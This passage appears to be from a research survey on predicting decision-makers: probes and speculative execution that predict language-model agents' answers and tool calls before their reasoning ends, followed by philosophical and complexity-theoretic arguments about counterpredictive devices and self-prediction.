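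People spent more time on problems in the hard region and answered fewer of them correctly. In *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance* (2022), Franco and colleagues found the same pattern in the traveling-salesman and satisfiability problems. An observer can thus use a few sums to estimate how long people will take and how often they will be right, without solving the problem or knowing how anyone will try to solve it.

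## Predicting the answers and actions of language models before they finish reasoning

Language models often write pages of reasoning before they answer a question or take an action. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes a full pass through the network. Rerunning the model with the same random numbers predicts its answer but takes just as much computation. To use less, a predictor has to reach the answer without most of the reasoning.

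Researchers have tried two kinds of predictor. One is a smaller or faster model that predicts a larger model's next step. The other is a probe, like those researchers trained on chess networks, that predicts how a run will end from the larger model's activations partway through. Such a probe is often just a weighted sum of the activations, with weights that researchers fit to finished runs.

### Guessing an agent's next step

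An agent built on a language model chooses an action, such as a web search, and waits for the result before starting the next step. In speculative execution, which engineers borrowed from processor design, a faster model guesses the outcome of the current step so that the system can start the next one early. The system keeps this early work if the guess was right and discards it otherwise. The agent therefore behaves exactly as it would have without the guesses.

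Speculative execution therefore tests predictability directly, because even a sensible guess saves time only if it matches what actually happens.

*Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on chess between two copies of GPT-5, both set to reason at length. While one player was thinking, GPT-5 with a low reasoning setting guessed three possible moves, and the other player started preparing a reply to each. One of the three guesses was right 54.7 percent of the time, and play took 19.5 percent less time on average.

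The saving is much smaller than the hit rate, and their mathematical model of the process helps to explain why. If p is the probability that a guess is right, α is the guesser's speed and β is the agent's speed, the share of time saved in a long task approaches

p/(1 + p) × α/(α + β).

The first factor can't exceed one half, because the system looks only one step ahead. After a correct guess the next step is already under way, and the system makes no new guess until that step ends. With p = 0.547, even a guesser that took no time would save only about 35 percent. The real guesser took time, and some of the positions it guessed correctly needed little thought anyway.

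Hit rates were lower in other tasks. In a simulated online shop, the guesser had to predict what a customer would ask and which database calls the agent would then make. It got 22 to 38 percent of the calls right. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, the hit rate was at most 46 percent with three guesses.

*Speculate with Memory* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a guesser could improve with experience. The guesser, GPT-4.1-mini, made guesses about agents running on GPT-5.4 or GPT-5-mini. The guesser's memory recorded which actions tend to follow which, similar past episodes, and its own repeated mistakes. A predicted action counted as correct only if the action and all its details were right.

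| Task | What the guesser predicts | Hit rate without memory | Best hit rate with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Agent's action | 19.8% | 23.7% |
| Web browsing with images | Agent's action | 12.5% | 17.4% |
| Customer service | Environment's response, then agent's action | 12.7% | 19.9% |
| HotpotQA | Environment's response, then agent's action | 20.5% | 27.5% |
| Household tasks | Environment's response | 16.3% | 40.0% |
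| Planning puzzles | Environment's response | 17.6% | 33.8% |

These rates are lower than those of Ye and colleagues partly because they are for a single guess. Memory helped most in predicting the environment, such as what the agent would see when it opened a cupboard, and much less in predicting what the agent would do.

### An agent that predicts itself

*SPORK* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent as its own predictor. After the agent's first token, the system makes a copy that has to write a tool call immediately, while the original goes on reasoning. In tests with the open model Qwen3-32B, the copy and the original chose the same tool between 74.6 and 99.6 percent of the time across five benchmarks.

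The arguments of the call were much harder to predict than the tool. On GAIA, whose questions require web searches, a copy made at the start of the reasoning named the right tool 98.3 percent of the time but got the arguments, such as the search terms, exactly right only 7.6 percent of the time. The figure for arguments rose to 61.0 percent when the researchers made the copy after 80 percent of the reasoning, and to 97.5 percent when they made it at the end.

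The copy also can't predict that the original agent will call no tool, because the system forces the copy to write a call. On 11 turns in a customer-service benchmark, the original called no tool, and on nine of those turns the copy wrote the call that the original should have made.

Waiting longer makes the guess more accurate but leaves less time to save. Speculation breaks even when a × t = T, where a is the share of guesses the system accepts, t is the time each accepted guess saves, and T is the delay each attempt adds. In Bai and colleagues' system, an attempt takes about 0.35 seconds, so if half the guesses are right, each correct one has to save at least 0.7 seconds. The copy's confidence helps determine when to guess. On GAIA, the copy gave the tool name an average probability of 0.90 when its prediction was right and 0.46 when it was wrong. The full system reduced the median time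 per question from 34.7 to 31.2 seconds.

### Reading a choice before the reasoning starts

A probe doesn't need to generate any text. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would call a tool, using its activations from just before the first reasoning token. Given a random case in which the model calls a tool and a random case in which it doesn't, guessing would rank the first higher 50 percent of the time. The probes did so more than 90 percent of the time in all four combinations of two small open models and two benchmarks, and more than 95 percent of the time in three.

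The score dropped soon after the reasoning began, then returned to nearly 100 percent by the end. The probe read the same choice at the start and the end more than 80 percent of the time.

The researchers tested whether these activations influence the choice by adding or subtracting the average difference in activations between cases with and without a tool call. This reversed between 7 and 79 percent of choices, depending on the model and benchmark, while an adjustment calculated from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. The model normally explains that it can't play music, but with the altered activations, its reasoning leads it to set the volume to 100.

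This is good evidence that the activations affect the choice. But Esakkiraja and colleagues kept applying the adjustment while the model reasoned, so the experiment doesn't show that the state before reasoning was enough to determine the choice. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes similar results by Cox and colleagues, whose probes could predict the final answer before reasoning began on most of their tasks.

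A probe can also score well because the request itself reveals the choice, for instance when none of the available tools fits it. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, checked for this by training a second classifier that saw only the text. In their task, a model follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. Before the model (Qwen3-8B) started reasoning, the probe scored 66.4 percent and the text classifier scored 63.1 percent on the same measure, so the activations added almost nothing to the text. After the reasoning, the probe scored 97.6 percent. When Mendi and Bent trained the same model to choose without reasoning, a probe could predict its choice immediately, with a score of 99.7 percent.

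For an observer who only wants a prediction, it doesn't matter whether a probe detects a decision or some feature of the request. The comparison with predictions from text still matters, because it shows whether access to the activations improves the prediction.

### How early answers appear on easy and hard questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used three methods to predict the final answers of two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, from their partial reasoning on multiple-choice questions with four options. The first was a probe that predicted the answer by combining the activations from all the tokens so far. The second, "forced answering", cut the reasoning off and made the model answer at once. In the third, another language model read the text so far and reported whether the reasoning had reached an answer.

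On MMLU, a broad test that mostly requires recalling facts, the probe and forced answering predicted the model's final answer accurately almost from the beginning, long before the answer was apparent from the text. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's final answer a probability of at least 90 percent throughout. One of the questions asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's prediction never changed.

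On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Early predictions on MMLU could also be confident but wrong. On a question about Python 3, the probe assigned 90 percent confidence to an answer that was correct for Python 2. Later in its reasoning, the model identified the difference between the versions and changed its answer.

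Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning. With Qwen3-4B, the answer changed in only 32 percent of queries, and the model wrote 760 more tokens on average after the last change. But the results varied greatly between tasks:

| Task | Answer never changed | Answer never changed, ignoring brief changes |
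|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% | 98.8% |
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 67.0% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 63.0% |
| Giving a numerical answer | 19.4% | 23.5% |

An average over these tasks therefore depends mostly on how many queries of each type it includes. Some of the difference also comes from the number of possible answers, since a random guess matches the final answer a quarter of the time when there are four options but almost never when the answer is a number.

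While a model is still reasoning, nobody can be sure that its latest change of answer is the last. Datta and colleagues therefore trained a probe to estimate how likely the current answer was to be the final one. Stopping the reasoning once this estimate was high enough saved about 500 tokens per question and reduced accuracy by less than 2 percent. On numerical questions, saving 1,000 tokens reduced accuracy by about 4 percent.

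Models also write reasoning that doesn't change their answer when the questions are hard. On GPQA-Diamond, competition mathematics and a set of very difficult expert questions, answers changed more often, but the models still wrote 32 to 67 percent of their reasoning after the last change.

### Answers that appear only at the end

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) reports the opposite result for grade-school arithmetic. Garcia gave two small models 200 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, and stopped them after each reasoning step to ask for the answer.

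| Reasoning completed | Correct answers, 3-billion-parameter model | Correct answers, 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| One step | 2% | 2% |
| Two steps | 14% | 8% |
| Three steps | 27% | 14% |
| All | 56% | 49% |

After the first step, the models could answer only 3.5 and 4.1 percent of the problems they eventually solved. People find these problems much easier than MMLU questions about law or medicine, so difficulty for people doesn't explain the result. A model may be able to recall a legal definition in one pass, but each step of a word problem usually needs a number from the step before.

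*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) argues that a probe placed just before a model mentions an option may be detecting the word the model is about to write, not its final answer. Before a model writes a word, its activations have to contain the information needed to produce it.

They tested this on artificial puzzles in which Qwen3.5-4B reasons through a chain of rules to pick one of several candidates. Sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion, the probe identified it 18.2 percent of the time, about chance. The probe's accuracy rose to 39.3 percent four tokens before the answer and 85.7 percent one token before.

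Han and colleagues also looked at points where the model was about to mention a wrong candidate. At these points, a probe trained to predict the next candidate mentioned was right 96.6 percent of the time, while one trained to predict the final answer was right 22.1 percent of the time, slightly above chance. When they replaced the activations before one candidate's name with those from before another's, the model mentioned the other candidate next in 70 percent of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5 percent.

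The same researchers found the opposite on MMLU. With Qwen3-8B and a probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*, they could read the model's final answer much more reliably than the next option it would mention, even before it had mentioned any. When the model was going to answer incorrectly, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8 percent of the time and the correct one only 11.5 percent, so the probe wasn't simply solving the question. The researchers can't say what caused the reversal, because the model, task, probe and positions all changed between the two experiments. But the MMLU result supports the claim that answers to such questions can often be read early.

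Some of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "decided". A probe shows that information about the answer is present. Forced answering shows what the model would say if it had to stop, though *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) points out that this may push a model into an answer it would have reconsidered. A stricter test measures when the model's answer stops changing. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that a model's own answer usually became reliably correct only near the end of its reasoning, although probes could read relevant intermediate results throughout. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026), the preferred answer settled an average of about 17 tokens before the model wrote it. An observer can predict the answer at that point, but stopping the model then would save very little reasoning.

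### What an early prediction saves

The probe needs almost no computation. In the 4-billion-parameter model that Han and colleagues studied, each layer represents a token with 2,560 numbers, so the probe, a weighted sum of those numbers, takes 2,560 multiplications, while producing one more token takes billions. But the probe uses activations the model has already computed, so it can save only the remaining computation.

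Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1's reasoning once the probe's confidence was high. This saved 68 percent of the tokens on MMLU and 50 percent on GPQA-Diamond, while keeping 97 percent of the model's original accuracy on each. An observer who lets the model finish anyway gets the answer sooner but saves no computation.

Training the probe also takes compute, as with amortized planning in chess. If a developer generates 3,500 complete responses of 1,500 tokens each for training, and the probe then saves 500 tokens per question, it has to handle 10,500 questions to save as many tokens as the training responses used. Training takes less additional compute if the developer already has the responses from ordinary use.

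Forced answering is a poor way to save computation. According to *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026), following a single response this way can take dozens of extra calls to the model, which uses much more computation than letting the model finish. Forced answering is more useful for research and for labeling the examples that train a probe.

Speculative execution usually increases total computation, because the agent still carries out every step and the system also does work it throws away. In Ye and colleagues' mathematical model, making three different guesses with a combined hit rate of 54.7 percent would use about 2.6 times as many tokens as running the agent normally, even if the guesser saved as much time as possible. Launching only the guesses that seem likely to be right reduces the waste.

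The exception in their experiments was a task where inexact guesses were still useful. A slow model adjusted a Linux setting every 10 to 15 seconds, and a fast model made provisional adjustments every second in between. Together they found the best setting in about 13 seconds for 0.17 cents. The slow model alone took about 200 seconds and cost 2.18 cents, while the fast model alone settled on a worse setting.

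### When reasoning can be skipped

The copying argument implies a limit on how well anyone can predict a model's answers before it reasons. If the model is right on a share A of questions after reasoning, and a predictor's guesses, taken as answers, are right on a smaller share B, the guesses must differ from the model's answers on at least A − B of the questions. Han and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-4B solved 58 percent of a set of logic puzzles when it answered immediately and 85 percent after reasoning, so its immediate answers differ from its final ones on at least 27 percent of the puzzles. Any predictor that matched 95 percent of the final answers would solve at least 80 percent of the puzzles, so most of the accuracy gained by reasoning would be available without it.

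Early prediction should therefore work best where reasoning adds little accuracy, and the results mostly fit this. A model can often skip its reasoning when it can recall the answer or when the request largely determines the choice, as it often does when the model picks a tool, but not when the reasoning produces intermediate results it needs later. The same action can involve both kinds of choice. For example, Qwen3-32B's choice of tool was predictable from the start, but its search query wasn't.

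Which questions a model can answer by recall depends on the model, and a larger model may immediately answer a question that a smaller one has to work through step by step. Boppana and colleagues found that on MMLU, the final answers of larger models could be read earlier. Datta and colleagues found no consistent trend with size, but their models were all much smaller than DeepSeek-R1.

A model's answers can be hard to predict even when reasoning doesn't make them much more accurate. A model that switches between two wrong answers may be no more accurate after reasoning than before, but an observer would still have to wait to see which one it gives. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* suggests that reasoning text that leaves the answer unchanged could still help the model judge its own confidence or handle later questions in the same conversation. A test of the final answer alone wouldn't detect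 either effect.

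## Predicting a decision-maker that can consult its own predictor

In every case so far, the agent chooses without knowing the prediction. But an agent could learn the prediction and do the opposite. Any prediction that such an agent learns will be wrong, even if the predictor knows everything about the agent and has unlimited computing time.

### A lamp that does the opposite

Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, describes a superintelligent computer that has to predict which of two bulbs will be on at noon. A simpler version uses one bulb. At 11:59 the computer must announce its prediction by pressing a button marked "light" or one marked "dark". Pressing "light" keeps the bulb off at noon and pressing "dark" turns it on, so the announcement is wrong either way.

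Write p for the announcement and f(p) for what the lamp then does. The announcement is correct only if f(p) = p. There are four ways to wire a lamp like this, and only one of them rules out a correct announcement:

| Wiring | After "light" | After "dark" | Correct announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always lights | Light | Light | "Light" |
| Never lights | Dark | Dark | "Dark" |
| Follows the announcement | Light | Dark | Both |
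| Reverses the announcement | Dark | Light | Neither |

This is the simplest diagonal argument. Given any predictor, it builds an agent that consults the predictor about itself and does the opposite.

Philosophers call the lamp in the last row a counterpredictive device. It is deterministic and easy to build. *Free will and the paradox of predictability* (Syrakos, 2024) gives a program of a few lines that asks the user to predict whether it will print "true" or "false", and then prints the other word. Anyone who reads the code knows how it will respond to each input.

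A secret prediction can therefore be correct. After the predictor presses "light", the predictor, or anyone who saw the button press, can write "dark" on a slip of paper and pocket it. The wiring only prevents a prediction from being correct when it is also the lamp's input.

### Someone who can work out the prediction

In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that no physical system can predict all of its own future, even under classical physics. According to Takács, part of his argument relied on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal theory that includes enough arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. Popper also argued, more simply, that once a system gets information about its predictor, its behavior depends on what the predictor does, so the predictor has to predict itself.

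In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) tried to show that keeping a prediction secret doesn't always stop people from reacting to it, because they can sometimes work it out themselves. One of his examples is an insurance agent who turns down a driver after reading his accident record. The agent hasn't announced a prediction, but the driver can infer it and may drive more carefully as a result.

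Scriven's theorem concerns a chooser who has at least two options and cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about the difference between the best and worst options. For example, if one dinner is worth 10 to the chooser and another is worth 8, defying the prediction must be worth more than 2. The chooser must also know all the information the predictor uses and be able to work out what follows from it before choosing.

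Suppose the predictor's information correctly implies that the chooser will pick option m. The chooser can work out the same prediction and will then pick something else, which makes the prediction false. The predictor's information must therefore imply either a false prediction or none.

The chooser could also pick at random, but with n equally likely options, the predictor would still be right with probability 1/n. If the chooser instead works out the prediction and picks something else, that probability falls to zero.

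A defier with more options is also harder for outsiders to predict. The lamp has only two options, so an onlooker who knows the prediction also knows what the lamp will do. If a person has 100 options and avoids the predicted one, the onlooker knows only that they will choose one of the other 99. But a defier with n options can falsify at most n − 1 different predictions at once. For example, if one predictor predicts that the lamp will light and another that it will stay dark, one of them will be right.

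Scriven thought that a defier could also falsify statistical forecasts. If the forecast is that the defier will choose certain options r percent of the time, the defier can choose them 100 − r percent of the time. This falsifies every forecast except 50 percent. To falsify every forecast, the defier could choose those options every time if the forecast is 50 percent or lower, and never if it is higher.

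Scriven concluded that human behavior is essentially unpredictable, in the way that Gödel's theorem shows some statements to be essentially unprovable. More information could let an observer predict some previously unpredictable choices, but a defier with the same information could make other choices unpredictable.

### Why both sides cannot finish

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson replied that Scriven had tacitly assumed that the predictor and the defier could both have enough time to calculate in the same encounter. His argument needs the predictor to have enough time to work out what the defier will do, because otherwise its failure shows only that it was too slow. The argument also needs the defier to have enough time to repeat the predictor's calculation. But the more either of them calculates, the more the other has to calculate to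 keep up.

Suppose each side predicts the other by following its calculation step by step, which takes slightly more steps than the calculation itself. They cannot both finish, because each would need more steps than the other. If the defier has time for a million steps and the predictor for two million, the predictor can finish. The defier would need more than two million steps to learn the prediction, so it runs out of time and takes its default action. The predictor has followed the whole calculation, so it knows what that action will be. If the defier has five million steps instead, it can reproduce anything the predictor calculates, while the predictor cannot follow the defier to the end and can only guess.

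Lewis and Richardson accept that for any given predictor, there could be a defier with enough time to escape its predictions. They deny that this makes any defier unpredictable in principle, since for any given defier there could also be a predictor with enough time to predict it. Similarly, no number is the largest, because there is always a larger one.

One response is to imagine a defier with no deadline, who waits until it has either worked out the prediction or established that the predictor will never finish. Lewis and Richardson answer that if a defier can be unlimited, so can a predictor. The two would then calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson do not accept as possible even in principle.

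Their reply seems right about Scriven's argument, but it doesn't help a predictor that has to announce its prediction. The lamp has nothing to calculate and only has to reverse a signal, however long the predictor took to produce it. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, notes that extra time and computing power don't help the predictor, because its prediction always reaches the device before the device acts.

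### The paradox of predictability

In a deterministic universe, the laws of nature and the complete state of things at one time fix everything that happens later. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace described an intelligence that knows all the forces and positions at one moment and can calculate the whole future from them. This intelligence should be able to predict the lamp, but the lamp falsifies any prediction the intelligence announces. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability, and since 2010 they have disagreed about what, if anything, it shows about determinism.

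Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers distinguish a predictor outside the universe from one "embedded" in it. According to Takács, they hold that the paradox arises only if the predictor is embedded, the prediction reaches the system, and the system acts contrary to the prediction.

An embedded predictor's announcement is itself a physical event. Let p be the announcement and a be what the lamp does. In a deterministic universe, the initial state fixes both p and a, and nothing guarantees that they are equal. For instance, if the predictor presses "dark" whenever it can't find a consistent answer, it will press "dark" and the lamp will light. A predictor outside the universe can always set its forecast p* equal to a, because p* isn't one of the universe's events.

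So although the initial state of a deterministic universe implies what the lamp will do, a machine in that universe may be unable to output a correct prediction. The embedded predictor may even compute that it will press "dark" and that the lamp will then light, but it still can't press the correct button, because pressing "light" would keep the lamp dark.

Victor Gijsbers explains the paradox differently. He connects it to Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. He thinks it still seems paradoxical because we assume that making a rational prediction is up to us, whatever our circumstances. The lamp is a counterexample because its wiring prevents anyone from making a correct announcement.

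Syrakos objects that Turing's theorem is about what a program will do given unlimited time, whereas the lamp has to act by noon. We can find out what a program will do in its first million steps by running it for that many steps. The objection is fair for the halting problem itself, but the argument behind Turing's theorem also works with a deadline, as Lloyd's version below shows.

Takács agrees with Gijsbers that the source of the paradox is logical, and argues that the predictor and the lamp become one system once the prediction affects the lamp. She concludes that "scientific determinism" is false, by which she means the doctrine that a predictor could in principle calculate every event in advance. The lamp is a problem for that doctrine if the predictor has to be part of the universe and announce its results. But it is no evidence against determinism in the ordinary sense, since the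 lamp's behavior follows from fixed rules.

Ismael argues that no predictor inside the universe can know the universe's complete state. However many past events you know about, they are compatible with different futures unless you also know that nothing else exists that could interfere. In relativity, for example, what happens here one second from now can depend on events happening now almost 300,000 kilometers away, and no signal from those events can have reached us yet.

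This is a real limit on prediction, but it doesn't seem to explain why the predictor fails with the lamp. A predictor may know everything relevant to a lamp in a well-shielded room and still be unable to announce correctly what the lamp will do. A predictor could also guess the state of the universe correctly, and any announcement it made to the lamp would still be false. Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, argue that we need not deny that an all-knowing predictor could exist. They imagine a being that receives information directly from the future, without calculating anything. It couldn't correctly tell you that you will have eggs for breakfast if hearing this would make you choose something else.

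Ismael's explanation also has a second part, which fits the lamp better. Every route from the predictor's information to the lamp's behavior passes through the prediction itself, so the predictor has to know what it will predict before it can predict anything. She notes that such interference is negligible when the subject is the cosmos or the tides, but common in social life, where published election forecasts can affect who votes. It can also make predictions come true. If the lamp follows the announcement, the predictor can choose either answer and be right, much as people can often make their statements about their own future actions true. (Whether people can assign probabilities to options they are still deciding about is a separate dispute.)

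In 2022 Dorst argued that the paradox favors a Humean view of the laws of nature. On this view, laws summarize events rather than govern them, so the laws depend partly on future events, including what counterpredictive devices do. Syrakos replies that the paradox arises just as easily when the laws are fixed and completely known.

His example is a miniature universe of five dominoes and a heavy block. The first domino falls and topples the next, and so on. The block fits into either of two slots. In the nearer slot it props up the last domino, and in the farther slot it lets the domino fall. The predictor must put the block in the nearer slot to announce that the last domino will fall, and in the farther slot to announce that it will stand. Anyone can predict what will happen with the block in either slot, but no announcement can be correct, because a correct one would require a combination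 of events that the laws of this universe exclude.

In another of Syrakos's examples, a physics student has to predict how many seconds will pass before a pencil hits the floor, and must announce the answer by holding the pencil for that many seconds before letting go. Every answer is too low because the pencil also takes time to fall. This isn't evidence that falling pencils are unpredictable or free. Syrakos concludes that people's ability to defy predictions isn't evidence of free will either, since their brains might do this as mechanically as a lamp's wiring.

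Of these explanations, the one from Rummens and Cuypers and from Syrakos seems sufficient for the lamp. It requires no special view about the laws of nature or what a predictor can know. It also implies that the lamp, unlike a perfect packer, takes almost no computation to predict, as long as the prediction doesn't reach the lamp.

### Predicting deciders that have a deadline

A decider that isn't given the prediction has to compute it, so the amount of computation required matters again. The physicist Seth Lloyd studied this case using complexity theory. *A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) represents a decider as a program that receives a description of a problem and answers yes or no.

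If deciders have unlimited time, Turing's theorem directly implies that no program can determine, for every decider and problem, whether the decider will reach a decision and, if so, what it will be. Lloyd therefore also considers deciders with a deadline of T steps, where T may grow with the combined length of the decider's program and the problem. If a decider hasn't answered by the deadline, its answer counts as "no". A predictor can then always find the answer by running the decider's program until the deadline, but Lloyd proves that any general method for predicting such deciders must sometimes take longer than the decider itself. The proof uses a technique that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns devised in 1965.

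The word "diagonal" comes from a table like this one. Each row shows one decider's answers. The problems are descriptions of the deciders, so problem 3 is the text of decider 3's program.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **Yes** | No | No | Yes |
| Decider 2 | No | **No** | Yes | Yes |
| Decider 3 | Yes | Yes | **Yes** | No |
| Decider 4 | No | Yes | No | **No** |
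| Opposite of the diagonal | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The last row differs from decider 1 on problem 1, from decider 2 on problem 2, and so on. It therefore can't match any decider in the table, however long the table is. But a predictor that could fill in the table quickly enough would let us build a decider with the last row's answers, and the full table includes every decider that meets the deadline.

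In detail, the proof goes as follows.

1. Suppose F is a general predictor. Given any program d and problem k, it outputs the decision that d reaches on k by the deadline.
2. Build a decider D. Given a problem k, D treats k as a program as well, runs F on program k with problem k, and answers the opposite of what F outputs.
3. D is a program, so it has a description. Give D this description as its problem. D now runs F to find out what D will decide in this very situation.
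4. If F finishes early enough for D to answer before the deadline, F is wrong. When F outputs "yes", D answers "no", and when F outputs "no", D answers "yes".
5. F can therefore be right only if it finishes too late for D to use its output. D then misses the deadline, which counts as "no", and F can correctly output "no".

Suppose the deadline is a million steps, and D needs a thousand steps to copy its problem and reverse F's output. F must then take more than 999,000 steps, or its prediction will be wrong. Lloyd says F must take more than the full million, because he doesn't count the steps for copying and reversing.

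Unlike the copying argument, this proof doesn't depend on the decider being good at anything. D's decisions are worthless, but a general predictor still can't finish much sooner than D's deadline.

### What Lloyd's theorem leaves open

The theorem shows only that a method that works for every decider must *sometimes* be slow. It doesn't imply Lloyd's stronger claim that anyone who wants to know a decision in advance must put in at least as much effort as the decider. For example, a program might calculate for a year before each answer but always answer "no", and someone who had noticed this could predict its answer instantly.

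Lloyd's own lunch orders are another counterexample. At a restaurant in Santa Fe that he and his wife visited for years, he would study the menu for a long time and feel that anything was possible. He then always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos, with posole instead of rice, as his wife had known all along he would.

An outsider with more time can also predict any decider that has a deadline, including D, by running its program with a step counter. Lloyd cites a proof by Hartmanis and Stearns that D's answers take at most about T² steps to compute, which is a trillion steps if the deadline T is a million. This is a worst-case bound for a simple theoretical machine. On an ordinary computer, running a copy of a program takes about as many steps as running the original.

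The theorem also concerns the number of steps, not the time they take, so a predictor that needs ten times as many steps as the decider will still finish first if its hardware is a hundred times faster. Lloyd imagines a computer that simulates a brain faster than real time and tells its owner what the owner will decide before the owner has decided. As in Lewis and Richardson's reply to Scriven, the side with enough extra computation wins. D can't defy this faster predictor because D's deadline would pass before D could finish working out the prediction.

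Lloyd shows that a decider able to simulate any other decider must sometimes take longer to answer questions about its own decisions than to make them. He thinks people feel free because, even if physical laws determine our decisions, we generally can't know them before we have gone through the process of deciding. This may explain part of the feeling, but the theorem shows only that self-prediction is sometimes slower, and most of us can predict many of our own choices, such as whether we will go to work tomorrow.

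### Whether a predictor must recreate the agent

A fast outsider can predict an agent by running the agent's program, which repeats the agent's calculation. In *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, Krumm and Müller (2021) ask whether exact prediction usually requires repeating the calculation, however much time the predictor has.

Krumm and Müller imagine a cook named John who knows how to make thousands of breakfasts. One morning he remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. The night before, researchers scanned his apartment, including his brain, and locked the data in a safe with a computer that simulates what he will do. The simulation correctly predicts the omelette. John might worry that his memories had nothing to do with his choice, since a sealed computer could predict it without them. Krumm and Müller argue that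 what matters is whether the simulation had to contain something that corresponds to his thoughts about his wife, not whether the computer finishes before or after breakfast. If it did have to, John's thoughts are still the source of the decision, because the computer has produced them a second time.

They call this property computational sourcehood. A process has it if reproducing its outputs typically requires an almost exact step-by-step simulation of the process. They conjecture that most processes have it.

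Krumm and Müller state the conjecture in terms of Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on a tape. A universal Turing machine can reproduce the outputs of any other machine from a description of it. Textbook universal machines do this step by step, so one can read off the simulated machine's state at each stage. The conjecture is that every universal machine must do something similar for most of the machines it imitates. Krumm and Müller tried four ways of making this precise.

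A universal machine does not have to simulate every other machine step by step, so the first version is false. For example, one machine might calculate an enormous prime number, discard it and output nothing. A universal machine can include a special rule that recognizes this machine's description and stops at once. The same rule can cover infinitely many variants that differ only in parts they never use.

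The second version requires step-by-step simulation of only infinitely many machines. This is too weak, because those machines might all be trivial variants of one another. The third version therefore requires a "sufficiently diverse" set of machines and a "simple" function that can read each simulated machine's state from the universal machine's state. Krumm and Müller found problems with any obvious definition of "simple".

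If the definition of simulation is too broad, it includes machines that simulate nothing. For example, a clock machine ignores its input and adds one mark to its tape at every step. A reading function with a particular program built in can count the marks, run the program for that many steps and report the resulting state. The clock would then count as a simulation of every machine, although the reading function does all the computation. Limiting reading functions to a time proportional to the length of the data doesn't prevent this, because after a thousand steps the clock's tape has a thousand marks, which gives the reading function enough time to run a thousand steps of the program.

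A definition of simulation that is too strict excludes machines that do simulate others step by step. Krumm and Müller describe a universal machine that encrypts the simulated tape. At each step it decrypts only the symbol it needs, then encrypts it again. The key for each position takes a very long time to compute, and the machine erases it after use. The machine carries out every step of the original calculation, but no simple function can read the whole state at any moment. Krumm and Müller give an informal argument for this, not a full proof.

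Their fourth version replaces simplicity with preservation of structure. The universal machine should represent similar states of the simulated machine by similar states of its own. The encrypting machine could pass this test, since changing one simulated symbol changes one encrypted symbol. The clock fails because similar states of the simulated machine may correspond to very different numbers of marks. But Krumm and Müller have no satisfactory definition of "similar" and leave the conjecture open.

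Even if true, the conjecture would apply only to exact prediction by machines that can imitate every program. There could still be useful shortcuts for predicting particular agents, and predictors that are usually right. For example, the chess networks that pick Stockfish's move about 69 percent of the time don't repeat its search. The conjecture also wouldn't imply that John is hard to predict, since he might be an exception.

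### No best predictor for a given time budget

Predicting everything can take too long, so suppose predictors have a time budget. If the budget is defined only up to a constant factor, as is usual in complexity theory, no predictor within it can "dominate" all the others, meaning do nearly as well as each of them. Predictor L dominates predictor M if the probability L gives to the true sequence of observations never falls below some fixed fraction of the probability M gives to it. The fraction can be tiny, such as a billionth, but it can't keep shrinking as the sequence gets longer.

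To see why, let the budget for the nth observation be any constant multiple of 2ⁿ steps. Suppose an environment produces bits that look like coin flips to anyone who doesn't compute them. Computing the nth bit takes v × 2ⁿ steps, where v is the number of times n can be divided by two. Odd-numbered bits are easy, and bit 16 takes 4 × 2¹⁶ steps.

A predictor that spends 3 × 2ⁿ steps on bit n can compute most of the bits, but it has to guess those whose position is a multiple of 16. A second predictor that spends 4 × 2ⁿ steps can also compute bits 16, 48, 80 and every 32nd bit after that. Each of these bits doubles the probability that the second predictor assigns to the true sequence, relative to the first. The first 320 bits include ten of them, so by then the ratio is about 1,000, and it grows without limit.

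Both predictors are within the budget, because three and four are constants. The rival has the same problem with a third predictor that spends 5 × 2ⁿ steps, and so on. The argument assumes that such sequences exist, and it doesn't rule out a predictor that dominates every rival whose budget is substantially smaller.

For any predictor within the budget, some of this environment's bits take too long to compute. Unlike the lamp and Lloyd's decider D, the environment doesn't consult its predictor or act against its prediction.

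## Whether a person deciding what to do can assign probabilities to the options

A friend who has often had dinner with you might think there is a 70 percent chance that you will order red wine tonight. Some philosophers hold that deliberation crowds out prediction, as Isaac Levi put it, so you cannot rationally assign a probability to ordering red while you are still choosing between red and white.

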